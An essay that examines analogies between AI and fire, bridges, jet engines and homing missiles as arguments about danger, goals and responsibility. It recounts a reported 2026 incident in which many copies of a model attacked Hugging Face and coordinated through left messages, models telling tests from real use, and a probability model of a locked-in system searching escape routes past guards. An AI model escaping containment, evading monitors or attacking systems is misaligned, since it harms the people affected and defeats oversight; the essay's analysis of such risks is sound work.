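# Comparing AI to fire, jet engines and loaded guns: what the analogies show about goals, danger and responsibility

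## How comparisons with ordinary artifacts work as arguments about AI

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with something older and better understood, such as a fire, a thermostat, a jet engine or a loaded gun. The comparison usually carries part of the argument. A fire can burn down a house without wanting anything, so perhaps an AI system could do great damage without wanting anything either. Early jet engines failed often, and engineers made them safe by testing and repair, so perhaps engineers will do the same for AI. A gun harms nobody until someone fires it, so perhaps the danger of AI, and the blame, lies with its users. All of these sound reasonable when heard alone, yet they pull in different directions. (Fire is not an artifact, but people use it in these debates as if it were one.)

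Comparisons between AI and ordinary artifacts cause trouble partly because they address different questions: whether a thing can do harm, whether it has goals, whether anyone can control it, and who is responsible for the damage it does. "Goal-directed" here means that a thing behaves so as to bring about a particular outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. This doesn't imply that it has feelings, and how to test for it is disputed. A comparison can settle one of these questions without settling the others. A thermostat steers a room towards a set temperature and rarely hurts anyone, while a fire can destroy whole towns without having a goal. A gun is dangerous but fairly easy to control, and there is usually a person to blame when it goes off. A wildfire started by lightning is dangerous, hard to control and nobody's fault. Fire therefore shows that a thing can do harm without wanting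 to, but it is no evidence about whether AI systems want things.

### The other side of the comparison

Developers train modern AI systems on examples instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units in connected layers. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. When the network makes mistakes on the examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. The network picks up patterns from the data in this way, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The initial training uses billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound and takes weeks or months. Developers then refine the result, for instance by rewarding outputs they like and penalising outputs they don't. The trained network is called a model.

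A model alone turns an input into an output and stops. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop and gives it a task, tools (a web browser, a memory, control of a computer) and permission to use them. Many comparisons fit one much better than the other. A file of weights on a disk is a bit like a gun in a drawer, because it does nothing until someone runs it. That comparison is a poor fit for an agent with access to a company's email and servers, which may take hundreds of steps between one human instruction and the next.

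### From likeness to conclusion

Philosophers have a standard way of writing such arguments down. The familiar thing is the source, S, and the thing under discussion is the target, T. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives, the argument runs:

1. S and T share some known features.
2. S also has another feature, Q.
3. So T has Q too, or a feature much like it.

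The conclusion of an argument from analogy is never certain, and sometimes the similarities barely support it. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they also had inhabitants.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed laying out an analogy as a table, with the source in one column and the target in the other. The rows show the likenesses, while each column shows how the facts about one thing are related, for instance what having a moon has to do with supporting life. Reid had many likenesses, but there was little connection in the Earth's column between them and life.

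Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge an analogy, as a run of British negligence cases shows. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a consumer who fell ill because the bottle contained a dead snail. The maker owed her reasonable care because the harm was foreseeable and she had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair work made a lift collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, since he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift is much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but the courts treated the lift like the bottle because the maker's liability depended on the victim having no chance to check.

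The workman's knowledge is a relevant difference, meaning a difference between source and target that breaks the link the argument depends on. Lifts are also made of steel and bottles of glass, but that difference doesn't matter. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) makes a related point in *Analogy*, defining an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are similar. So the fact that a jet engine is metal and a model is a list of numbers is not, by itself, an objection to comparing them.

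An analogy that matches more relations is not always a better argument, though. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Present-day Mars is colder than ancient Mars, so it matches Antarctica more closely. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is more promising for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, despite the looser match.

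Besides resemblance, Hesse therefore required that the connections within the source be causal and that nobody had shown the essential ones to fail in the target. Physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid, and on Hesse's view that analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds both conditions slightly too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. It was a good guess, even though he knew of no causal connection between those properties and the attraction to pointed metal. The second condition is also hard to apply without knowing which conclusion the analogy is supposed to support, because that determines which connections are essential.

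In a 2010 book, Paul Bartha keeps the core of Hesse's idea and ties it to the particular conclusion being argued for. He says a good analogical argument meets two conditions. First, in the source, the shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature the arguer wants to project onto the target (the "prior association"). Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it (the "potential for generalization"). The connection can be a causal link, a mathematical proof or a statistical correlation, as long as the arguer says what it is. Applying this test to AI means asking why the fire or the engine has the feature in question, and then whether that reason applies to a trained network.

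### A worked example: bridges

In a 2020 conversation hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed about whether advanced AI threatens humanity. Pinker quoted an old remark of Russell's, "No one talks about building bridges that don't fall down", because people just call that building bridges. In the same way, Pinker said, AI that avoids idiotic disasters is simply AI, and not AI with extra safeguards. Written out in full, the argument looks something like this:

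1. A bridge is an artifact with a purpose, and a bridge that collapses fails at its purpose.
2. An AI system is an artifact with a purpose, and one that floods a town while regulating the water behind a dam fails at its purpose.
3. Among bridge builders, safety is part of ordinary competence.
4. That is so because bridge builders know what the structure has to do and what loads it will meet, and can predict from its parts whether it will stand.
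5. AI developers have, or will have, the same kind of knowledge about their systems.
6. Therefore safety will be part of ordinary competence in AI as well.

Pinker did not spell out the claims about knowledge in steps 4 and 5, but his conclusion needs something like them. Step 4 is well supported. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how engineers make things reliable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) They understand exactly what the thing they are building should do in every situation they care about, and which temperatures, vibrations, stresses and adversaries it will face. They use models that start from the tolerances of components and "firmly predict" that the whole will work. Then they check those models against simulations and physical tests.

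The argument runs into difficulty at step 5, the claim that AI developers know their systems in this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. A bridge, by contrast, carries a test load just as it would carry the same weight of traffic.

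Russell challenged the same step with a different argument. Intel tested its Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault in the circuitry, even though anyone can specify correct arithmetic. But nobody can give a powerful AI system a complete list of what people care about. Russell's example is the colour of the sky. Many people would be upset if it changed, but it appears on no list of human values because nobody has had to argue about it.

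On the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 40*, Russell also pointed out that bridges don't "think and participate and act in our democracy", whereas some AI systems may be starting to. This contrast becomes a relevant difference only through step 4, because bridge builders can list the conditions their structure will face, while a system that acts in the world keeps changing its own conditions.

Pinker answered that developers would "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything. This changes the argument, which now relies on developers holding back while they don't understand their systems, rather than on their understanding them. A comparison with bridges offers little evidence about whether developers in a competitive industry would hold back.

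Perhaps AI developers *ought* to treat safety as part of competence, as bridge builders do. The comparison supports this weaker conclusion quite well, and Russell, who made the comparison, would presumably agree. Step 5 could become true later if researchers learn to predict a model's behaviour from its weights.

### Refuting, predicting, illustrating

Some comparisons work even if the thing compared doesn't resemble AI in any respect. Suppose someone claims that only a thing that wants to hurt people can be dangerous. A house fire refutes this, because it is dangerous without wanting anything, and one exception is enough to refute a claim about all things. But the exception doesn't show whether AI itself is dangerous.

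A counterexample also has to address the claim that the opponent actually made. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Pinker responded to the argument that any intelligent system must protect its own existence, since it cannot achieve its goal if it no longer exists. He said that not all complex systems work to perpetuate themselves, since his iPhone does nothing to resist being dropped into a toilet and a bee dies when it stings. The phone does refute the claim about all complex systems, but the original argument was about systems that pursue a goal and can work out what would help, and the phone isn't one. The bee comes closer, because it shows that a creature can serve a goal by dying, which refutes "survival at all costs". It doesn't refute the more modest claim that staying in operation usually helps a system achieve its goal.

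A comparison needs much more support when it is used to make a prediction, because whatever caused the outcome in the familiar technology must also apply to AI. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker describes AI as "like any other technology", which people develop in increments, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. His evidence is that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He explains that governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations and change designs. Anyone who predicts the same for AI has to show that people will discover AI failures and use what they learn to change designs in the same way.

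A comparison between two things can support one prediction but not another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that nuclear weapons and advanced AI may both endanger whole societies, but that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy. That difference hardly affects the case for taking the risk seriously, but it matters a good deal when predicting whether the methods of nuclear arms control would work on AI.

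Some comparisons only illustrate a point that someone has argued for on other grounds. One is the best-known machine in the AI debate, which turns all available matter into paperclips because its makers asked for paperclips. Pinker objected that human bodies are a poor source of iron. Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the example famous, does not consider it a likely way for humanity to end, and that it is a thought experiment about how badly people judge the consequences of innocent-looking goals. If Russell is right, the objection about iron is beside the point, and the example cannot serve as evidence either. It is only as strong as the argument it illustrates, which is Russell's argument about incomplete lists of values.

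Even the best arguments from analogy are weak compared with a proof or a body of statistics. Kenny Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that people typically use analogies in domains they don't yet understand well enough for more definitive arguments. This probably explains much of the popularity of analogies in debates about AI.

### Fifty-five analogies, and the case against relying on one

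Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023) and sorted them by the aspect of AI each one highlights.

| Group | What it describes | Some of the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Software, black box, brain, alien |
| Operation | How it works | Optimization process, agent, pattern-matcher |
| Relation | How people relate to it | Tool, animal, slave, moral patient |
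| Function | How people use it | Weapon, adviser, the new fire or combustion engine |
| Impact | Its unintended effects | Pollutant, source of unanticipated risks |

Ordinary artifacts appear in several of the groups and draw attention to different things. For policymakers, calling AI a tool raises questions of reliability and engineering, while calling it a weapon raises questions of proliferation and tracing. Maas's table lists fire alongside electricity as a technology that finds uses everywhere, and the comparison emphasizes economic matters: ubiquity, industrial change, and who gains and who loses. It doesn't cover harm without intent, which is the reason fire appears in arguments about danger. Readers therefore learn very little from a comparison of AI to fire until they know which feature of fire it relies on.

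Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, describes a scale of metaphors that runs from tool through system, organism and human to superhuman and mythical being, with more agency at each step. The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks* uses four comparisons, each of which raises a different worry. Software has bugs, some of which appear only in use. Complex systems such as finance can collapse with little warning. Agents may pursue interests other than those of the people they act for, and a more advanced species may displace a less advanced one. People who disagree about the risk may be disagreeing about which of these comparisons applies. That seems right, and it means that the choice of comparison settles much of the argument in advance.

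Maas does not rank the analogies. He writes that in some sense an analogy cannot be wrong, only more tenuous or less suitable for a given purpose, and he advises asking which features a comparison hides and what other comparisons were available. This is sensible advice about framing, and researchers can measure how much framings sway an audience. But it is too lenient for arguments, because an inference from the safety of bridges to the safety of AI can be wrong.

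In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to articles that say AI is just like some familiar thing and conclude that it is therefore nothing new, or certain to have some particular effect. He thinks modern AI is a fundamentally new kind of object and that no single metaphor captures all its essential elements.

Barak's best evidence concerns the "stochastic parrot". The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues coined this phrase for language models, meaning that the models stitch words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Barak grants that this is literally true of how developers train them. He then compares two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 13 billion and 175 billion weights. Their training losses, where lower is better, were 1.97 and 1.73. A loss of L corresponds to giving the correct next word or word fragment a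 typical probability of e^(−L), so the larger model predicted only slightly better, at 17.7 percent against 14. But its accuracy on three-digit subtraction was 94.2 percent, against 9.2 for the smaller model, a difference that someone who knew only that both were stochastic parrots would not have predicted.

Barak questions even the comparisons he likes. He thinks human learning is a better metaphor for training a neural network than classical statistics is. People learn best when easy material comes first, so the metaphor implies that the same ordering should be extremely useful for networks, but Barak had yet to see a convincing demonstration that it was.

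Barak accepts narrower claims, either of the form "This aspect of AI is like X" or about particular systems used in a particular way. This is close to what Hesse and Bartha require, since naming the aspect is the first step in stating the link. But novelty weakens comparisons with AI less than Barak suggests. A new kind of object can still share the one feature an argument depends on, and an artifact used as a counterexample doesn't need to resemble AI.

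Barak also reasons by analogy when he explains why he doubts the paperclip scenario. He writes that humans have learned to diversify their investments and to be wary of pushing any single aim too far, and he suspects that highly intelligent AIs would know this too. Bartha's conditions also apply to this analogy. People learned to diversify largely by losing money or watching others lose it, and Barak's essay does not show that training gives an AI system a comparable reason to do so.

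## Fire: harm without intent

The argument from fire takes only a few lines to write out:

1. Fire has no mind, so it has no intentions. (To have an intention is to act in order to bring something about.)
2. Fire is dangerous. A fire that began in a London bakery in 1666 destroyed most of the city inside the old walls.
3. So at least one thing without intentions is dangerous.
4. So "it has no intentions" does not entail "it is not dangerous", whether "it" is a fire or an AI system.

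Both premises are true and the conclusion follows. Some people do make the inference that the argument refutes, or one close to it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a sceptic who rejects the popular dystopian picture of AI because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". The survey replies that intelligence without free will can still be dangerous. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that tales about AI acquiring a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. That may be true of the tales, but a language model can delete a company's files without a will to survive. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, criticises the habit of describing models as independent actors, but grants that a machine whose text opens applications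 or runs code acts in the world "whether it has intent or not".

The argument from fire removes one reason for leaving AI off the list of hazards, but it doesn't show how likely AI is to do harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe enough, uses the standard safety-engineering distinction between a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, and risk, which combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Insurers can estimate how often houses burn from records of past fires in similar houses, but those records are no use for AI. According to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress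 and kill other people. The argument from fire is equally compatible with Hubinger's estimate and with one a thousand times smaller.

Numbers like these have to come from somewhere else, such as a survey. In *AGI risk*, a forum user called technicalities (2021) multiplied three median answers from a survey of 352 AI researchers: a 75 percent chance of AGI within a century, a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and a 75 percent chance that making AGI safe is at least as hard as making it capable. The result is roughly 3 percent. The writer rightly calls the multiplication illicit, because medians taken across many people don't combine like one person's probabilities.

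People also use "without intent" to mean "without malice", and the fire analogy is less helpful for that meaning. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI could threaten humanity without anyone misusing it, because it might arrive at subgoals that "cause it to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is something a system pursues because it helps with a goal that someone gave it. Such a system would bear nobody ill will, but it would be acting to achieve a goal, which fire never does.

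### AI as a natural disaster

Some people extend the argument by asking their audience to think of AI as a natural disaster, partly for tactical reasons. Phrases like "malignant AI" lead listeners to wonder why a machine would hate people, and most conclude that it wouldn't. The speaker then has to explain that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that many different goals would lead it to take the same dangerous steps. These people prefer to start with what the system can do, which they argue is enough to put the burden of proof on those who say it is safe.

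A thought experiment meant to illustrate harm without intent uses Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library of every possible book. One of the books would have to contain a working plan for killing everybody, even though no mind devised it. Most people who found the book would do nothing with it, but burning it would still make sense because one reader in a hundred might follow the plan. A 1 percent chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million, about as many as died in the Second World War. An AI system that could work out such a plan therefore deserves the same caution as the book.

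A book is a poor example of a natural disaster because, unlike an earthquake, it does nothing until somebody reads it and acts. The thought experiment therefore still depends on an agent, the reader, and its 1 percent is a guess about how many readers are malicious or foolish. It also assumes that some plan would work despite everything people did to stop it. The tactical advice to ask what a system could do before asking about its goals is sounder, since the first question is usually easier.

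Salvaggio has a different objection, that talk of agency shifts accountability from a machine's design to the machine itself. Comparing AI to a natural disaster is worse in this respect, because nobody designs an earthquake. Salvaggio still finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, if people also ask what its designers were trying to get it to do.

### Who has to prove what

An AI system's capability alone can't shift the burden of proof to its developers. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and nobody asks their makers for a safety case. The system must at least be capable of serious harm, and even then, the usual reasons for shifting the burden include more than capability.

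*Affirmative safety* (2024) appeals to existing practice in high-risk industries with mature risk management, where the developer has to show that the risk stays below an acceptable level. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on a dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry in the *Nuclear Tests* case, which New Zealand had asked the International Court of Justice to continue. The judge thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof where the damage might be irreversible and the party threatening it may hold most of the relevant information. Both reasons apply fairly well to AI, since extinction is irreversible and developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. But the opinion was a dissent, and it supports a rule about who must produce the evidence. A developer's failure to prove that a model is safe doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

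*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) says that developers must establish safety at deployment and throughout a system's life, but concedes that complete proof is unlikely in some domains. An industry can meet a requirement to keep risk below an acceptable level, whereas requiring someone to disprove the risk first would have ruled out the use of fire.

Sceptics can answer that the argument takes the capability for granted. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that nobody knows how to build AI far beyond human control, or whether it is possible, and that it is "many, many key technical innovations away". If so, those who warn about it should first show that it can exist. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and control. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental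 convergence is incoherent*, counts it among sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, and says that such predictions have rarely come true.

Arepo's point is a fair reason to put less weight on the thesis, but it doesn't affect the argument from fire, which contains no predictions. Newport's answer is weaker than it looks, because nobody can know how many innovations away such machines are if nobody knows how to build them. The answer also covers only AI that escapes all control, and less capable systems can do damage too. *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, 1,200 running copies of an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a repository used by AI researchers, and compromised some data and security credentials. The harm was limited, but people could ask OpenAI for better evidence of safety without a theory of superintelligence.

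technicalities compares uncertainty about AI's dangers to uncertainty about a landmine. Someone who is truly uncertain whether there is a mine ahead doesn't step forward. That is good advice when nothing is lost by waiting, but people who wait to use AI may go without a useful technology. Walkers also cross most fields without worrying about mines, because they have no reason to suspect any there. So the landmine argument needs some prior reason for suspicion and a view about what is lost by waiting.

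### A slightly misaimed beam

*Poorly-Aimed Death Rays*, an online essay, argues that a tiny error can cause a disaster if there is enough power behind it. In its thought experiment, an engineer has to destroy Jupiter by firing a beam through a long tunnel from a cavern under a volcano. Striking a crystal produces the beam, whose power rises extremely steeply with the force of the blow and whose direction is hard to predict. After many trials at low power, the engineer can predict the direction with 97 percent confidence and fires at full power. The beam grazes the tunnel wall and destroys the Earth.

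The engineer then tries a series of remedies. Shielding fails because the beam is too strong for it. An off switch fails because the beam does its damage before anyone can react. Firing several beams together to cancel their errors fails because the errors don't cancel exactly. Low power is safe but doesn't move Jupiter. None of these failures requires the crystal to want anything, and the essay concludes that "accidentally killing us all is a natural property of superintelligence".

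The essay acknowledges that the story doesn't prove the analogy valid. The conclusion holds for AI only if small errors of aim do enormous damage, correction comes too late, and weaker systems are useless for the job. The story assumes all three, but many powerful things tolerate small errors. A ship a degree off course usually has days to correct it, and a power station that produces slightly too much electricity doesn't destroy the town. Whether AI is more like the ship or the beam depends on how fast it acts and whether people can undo what it does.

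A reader commented that an AGI without volition would be "incomparably safer", and dangerous only in the way that many powerful technologies are. This claim is more careful than the one that fire refutes. Another reader replied that at least 97 percent of deaths worldwide happen without anyone's volition. That counters the idea that only deliberate acts kill on a large scale. But the figure mostly reflects disease, which threatens everyone all the time, so it can't show whether removing volition from a machine makes it safer. Testing that would require comparing two equally powerful things, only one of which looks for ways around obstacles.

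### Spreading and searching

Fire ignites whatever is close enough and dry enough. If a road stops it, it doesn't look for another way across. A simple model shows why this makes fire controllable.

Suppose that each burning patch of land has four unburnt neighbours, and that each neighbour catches fire with probability 0.2. On average, then, a burning patch ignites r = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 others. Those ignite 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. The expected size of the whole fire, counting the first patch, is

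1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 patches.

The average is five patches, but about 41 percent of these fires (0.8⁴) never leave the first patch, while a few burn dozens. As long as r is below 1, every fire eventually dies out. On a windy day the probability might rise to 0.3, which makes r = 1.2, and a fire can keep growing for as long as there is land to burn. Firebreaks that separate each patch from just one of its four neighbours leave three quarters of the routes open, but they bring r down to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the average fire then burns 10 patches before dying out.

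The model assumes that patches catch fire independently, with the same probability everywhere, and that each burning patch always has four unburned neighbours. On a real map, most burning patches have at least one neighbour that has already burned, so the model overestimates the spread. It also leaves out embers that fly over firebreaks, and in that respect it underestimates the spread.

Now suppose that a system is locked in and there are 20 possible ways out, each of which somebody has left open with probability 5 percent. One random try succeeds 5 percent of the time. A system that tries them all succeeds unless all 20 are shut, which gives

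1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent.

This calculation assumes that the routes are independent, that one open route is enough, and that failed attempts have no consequences. If the same lock secures all 20 routes, so that all are open or none is, trying them all succeeds only 5 percent of the time. If the routes are independent but guards notice one failed attempt in five and then end the search, the searcher's chance of success falls from 64 to about 21 percent. Without guards, halving the chance that each route is open only lowers the searcher's chance from 64 to 40 percent. To bring it down to 5 percent, the defender has to reduce the chance that each route is open to about a quarter of one percent. Partial barriers can stop a fire, but nearly every barrier has to hold against a patient searcher that nobody is watching.

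The jump from 5 to 64 percent overstates the advantage of searching, because it compares one try with twenty. A blind process that made 20 random tries, without tracking which routes it had tried, would succeed about 48 percent of the time. Most of the jump therefore comes from repeated tries, which a fire pressing against a long firebreak also makes. Searching makes a much bigger difference when there are many routes and little time. If one route in 2,000 is open and there is time for 20 tries, random tries without repeats succeed 1 percent of the time. A searcher that can narrow the possibilities to 40, including the open route, succeeds half the time.

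technicalities makes the same contrast in words, saying that nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pandemics "don't follow you, don't react to your countermeasures". This is truest of climate change. Pathogens evolve resistance to drugs, and the people who would fight a nuclear war certainly react. Azhar's example is closer to AI. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer using weaknesses its author had designed it to exploit. Within a day it infected some 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. That was fast, but the worm was still much more like a fire than like a burglar. Azhar contrasts it with AI models that can search through and recombine what people know about networks and security, and argues that the resulting risk doesn't depend on agency, volition or consciousness. The sums agree, since nothing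 in them refers to a mind. They can't show whether AI systems really do search in this way, which depends on how the systems behave.

### Learning to live with fire

Optimists about AI also compare it to fire. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said in 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire, and he repeated the comparison on television in 2023 (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*). *Quote of the day by Google CEO Sundar Pichai* featured it in June 2026 (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). But in 2018 Pichai also said of fire, "Well, it kills people, too", and added that people had learned to harness it and still had to overcome its downsides.

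Comparing AI to fire can be a claim about AI's importance, which has no bearing on safety, or a prediction that people will overcome its downsides as they overcame those of fire. The prediction depends on the same conditions holding for AI. People survived their early mistakes with fire and could see what had gone wrong. Fire also stayed the same while they learned. Water puts out a burning table today for the same reason it did in 1666, and fire has not adapted to the methods used against it. Lessons about AI would not stay useful for as long if new systems failed in new ways or found ways past the old safeguards.

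The physicist Max Tegmark accepts the history but draws a different conclusion. In an essay carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), Tegmark wrote that "we messed up with fire and then invented fire extinguishers", and did much the same with cars and seat belts, but called this an awful strategy for technologies where a single mistake is unacceptable. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* makes the same point by noting that society spends more on safety for nuclear reactors than for mousetraps. Similar advice appeared in The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (October 2026).

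In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology in general is coming to need more precaution and less repair. He calls nuclear power a particularly bad example, since excessive precaution has arguably killed it. Technologies have mostly improved gradually, so it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems before trying to prevent more of them. Tegmark's case therefore depends on AI being a huge exception that could kill everyone the first time something goes wrong, and Hanson finds the book's arguments for this thin. They disagree about whether small failures will come before large ones and resemble them closely enough to teach people something, and the fire analogy can't settle that. People survived the attack on Hugging Face and could study it, which is some evidence on Hanson's side but doesn't show that the next failure will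 be survivable.

The blog post *What Managing the Risks of Fire Can Teach Us* also argues from this history that many small fires were safer than one big one. Hearths, forges and lighthouses each had their own fire. If one went out or got out of control, the others kept burning. The post recommends many diverse AI systems, each with its own safeguards, rather than a single dominant one.

The post's argument works if the danger is that every system fails together. If ten independent systems each have a 10 percent chance of going badly wrong, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and if one failure is enough for a catastrophe, ten systems are much more dangerous than one. London in 1666 had thousands of separate hearths, and a fire that started in one of them burned down much of the city. The argument therefore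 holds only if each failure stays small or the other systems can contain it.

It also depends on the systems being independent, which is doubtful for AI. Developers can run thousands of copies of one model, which all share whatever flaws it has. In the Hugging Face attack, the copies exchanged thousands of messages and often left information for later copies to use. The copies ran separately, like fires in different hearths, but they worked together on the same problem.

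## Thermostats, homing missiles and toasters: what it takes for a machine to have a goal

Fire has no target, but a homing missile does, and people who worry about AI use the missile to answer anyone who claims that machines cannot have goals. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* points out that someone with a heat-seeking missile behind them would hardly exclaim, "I'm not worried, because machines can't have goals!" Written out, the argument is:

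1. The simplest explanation of the missile's flight is that it has the goal of hitting its target.
2. So at least one machine has a goal, in the "narrow sense" of behaving in a goal-oriented way.
3. That kind of goal is what threatens the person in front of the missile. Whether the missile feels anything makes no difference to them.
4. So a machine whose goals conflict with people's goals can threaten them without being conscious.

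The first two steps offer a counterexample, but they need some account of what it means to have a goal. A boulder rolling towards a village will also hit something, but few people would say that this is its goal.

### How a heat-seeking missile homes

Most missiles that home on aircraft use some form of proportional navigation, in which the missile turns until the direction of the target stops changing. Sailors use the same principle to avoid collisions: if another ship is getting closer and its bearing isn't changing, the two will collide unless one of them turns. A missile that always pointed straight at a crossing aircraft would end up behind it and have to turn harder and harder to stay with it.

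The rule is

a = N · V · λ̇

where a is the missile's sideways acceleration, V is the speed at which the gap is closing, and λ̇ ("lambda dot") is the rate at which the line of sight from missile to target rotates. N is a constant that the designers choose, usually between 3 and 5.

Suppose that the target is 5 kilometres away, that the gap is closing at 800 metres per second, and that the target is drifting across the missile's view at 100 metres per second. The line of sight then rotates at 100/5,000 = 0.02 radians per second, or a little over one degree. With N = 4, the rule gives

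a = 4 × 800 × 0.02 = 64 m/s²

which is about six and a half times the acceleration of gravity. Without any correction, the missile would miss by about 620 metres.

After that, the rate of rotation is proportional to the distance raised to the power N − 2, as long as the target holds its course, the gap keeps closing at the same speed and the missile responds instantly. With N = 4, the rate falls to a quarter by the time the distance has halved, so the missile needs an acceleration of only 16 m/s². With N = 1, the rate would double, and the missile would have to turn harder as it got closer. If the target swerves, the line of sight starts rotating faster and the missile turns harder in response. *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* (2010) explains that this feedback also lets a missile tolerate some error in its own sensors.

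Steering toward a target doesn't take much machinery. In early versions of the American Sidewinder missile, simple electronics kept a spinning mirror pointed at the heat source, and an amplified copy of the same signal moved the fins that steered the missile. At least two species of predatory fly steer by the same rule to catch their prey.

### Purpose as the correction of error

*The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the idea that a machine can have a purpose of its own to the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the difference between how things are and how they are supposed to be.

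Wiener and Bigelow turned this into a definition with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement is not directed towards any final state. A gun can also serve a purpose, but hitting something is not intrinsic to how it works, since anyone can fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, has a purpose built into its own operation.

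The torpedo has negative feedback, which means that its remaining error controls what it does next. If it is pointing too far left, it turns right. Positive feedback adds to what is already happening, as when a fire's heat dries and ignites more fuel, which produces more heat. On this account a fire has no purpose, because its feedback doesn't correct an error.

A machine with a purpose can still fail if it overcorrects. Suppose it is pointing 10 degrees to the left of its target. If each correction is half the error, the error shrinks to 5 degrees and then 2.5. If each correction is 2.2 times the error, the machine swings to 12 degrees on the right, then 14.4 on the left, and never settles. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings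 wider and wider as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) also distinguishes predictive from non-predictive pursuit. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. A missile that uses proportional navigation also curves towards a future meeting point, although nothing inside it calculates where that point is. Behaviour that looks like foresight is therefore weak evidence of planning.

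They admit that their definition is vague, since it counts behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. The standard is low enough that a thermostat easily meets it, but it does explain why the missile belongs in a different class from the boulder. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener came close to the missile argument. They imagined a car following a man in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the driver.

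### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question by looking at how an observer predicts what a thing will do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three main strategies. An observer taking the physical stance predicts from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. With the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. They would have to go back to the physical stance for a clock full of liquid helium, because it may not work as designed. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

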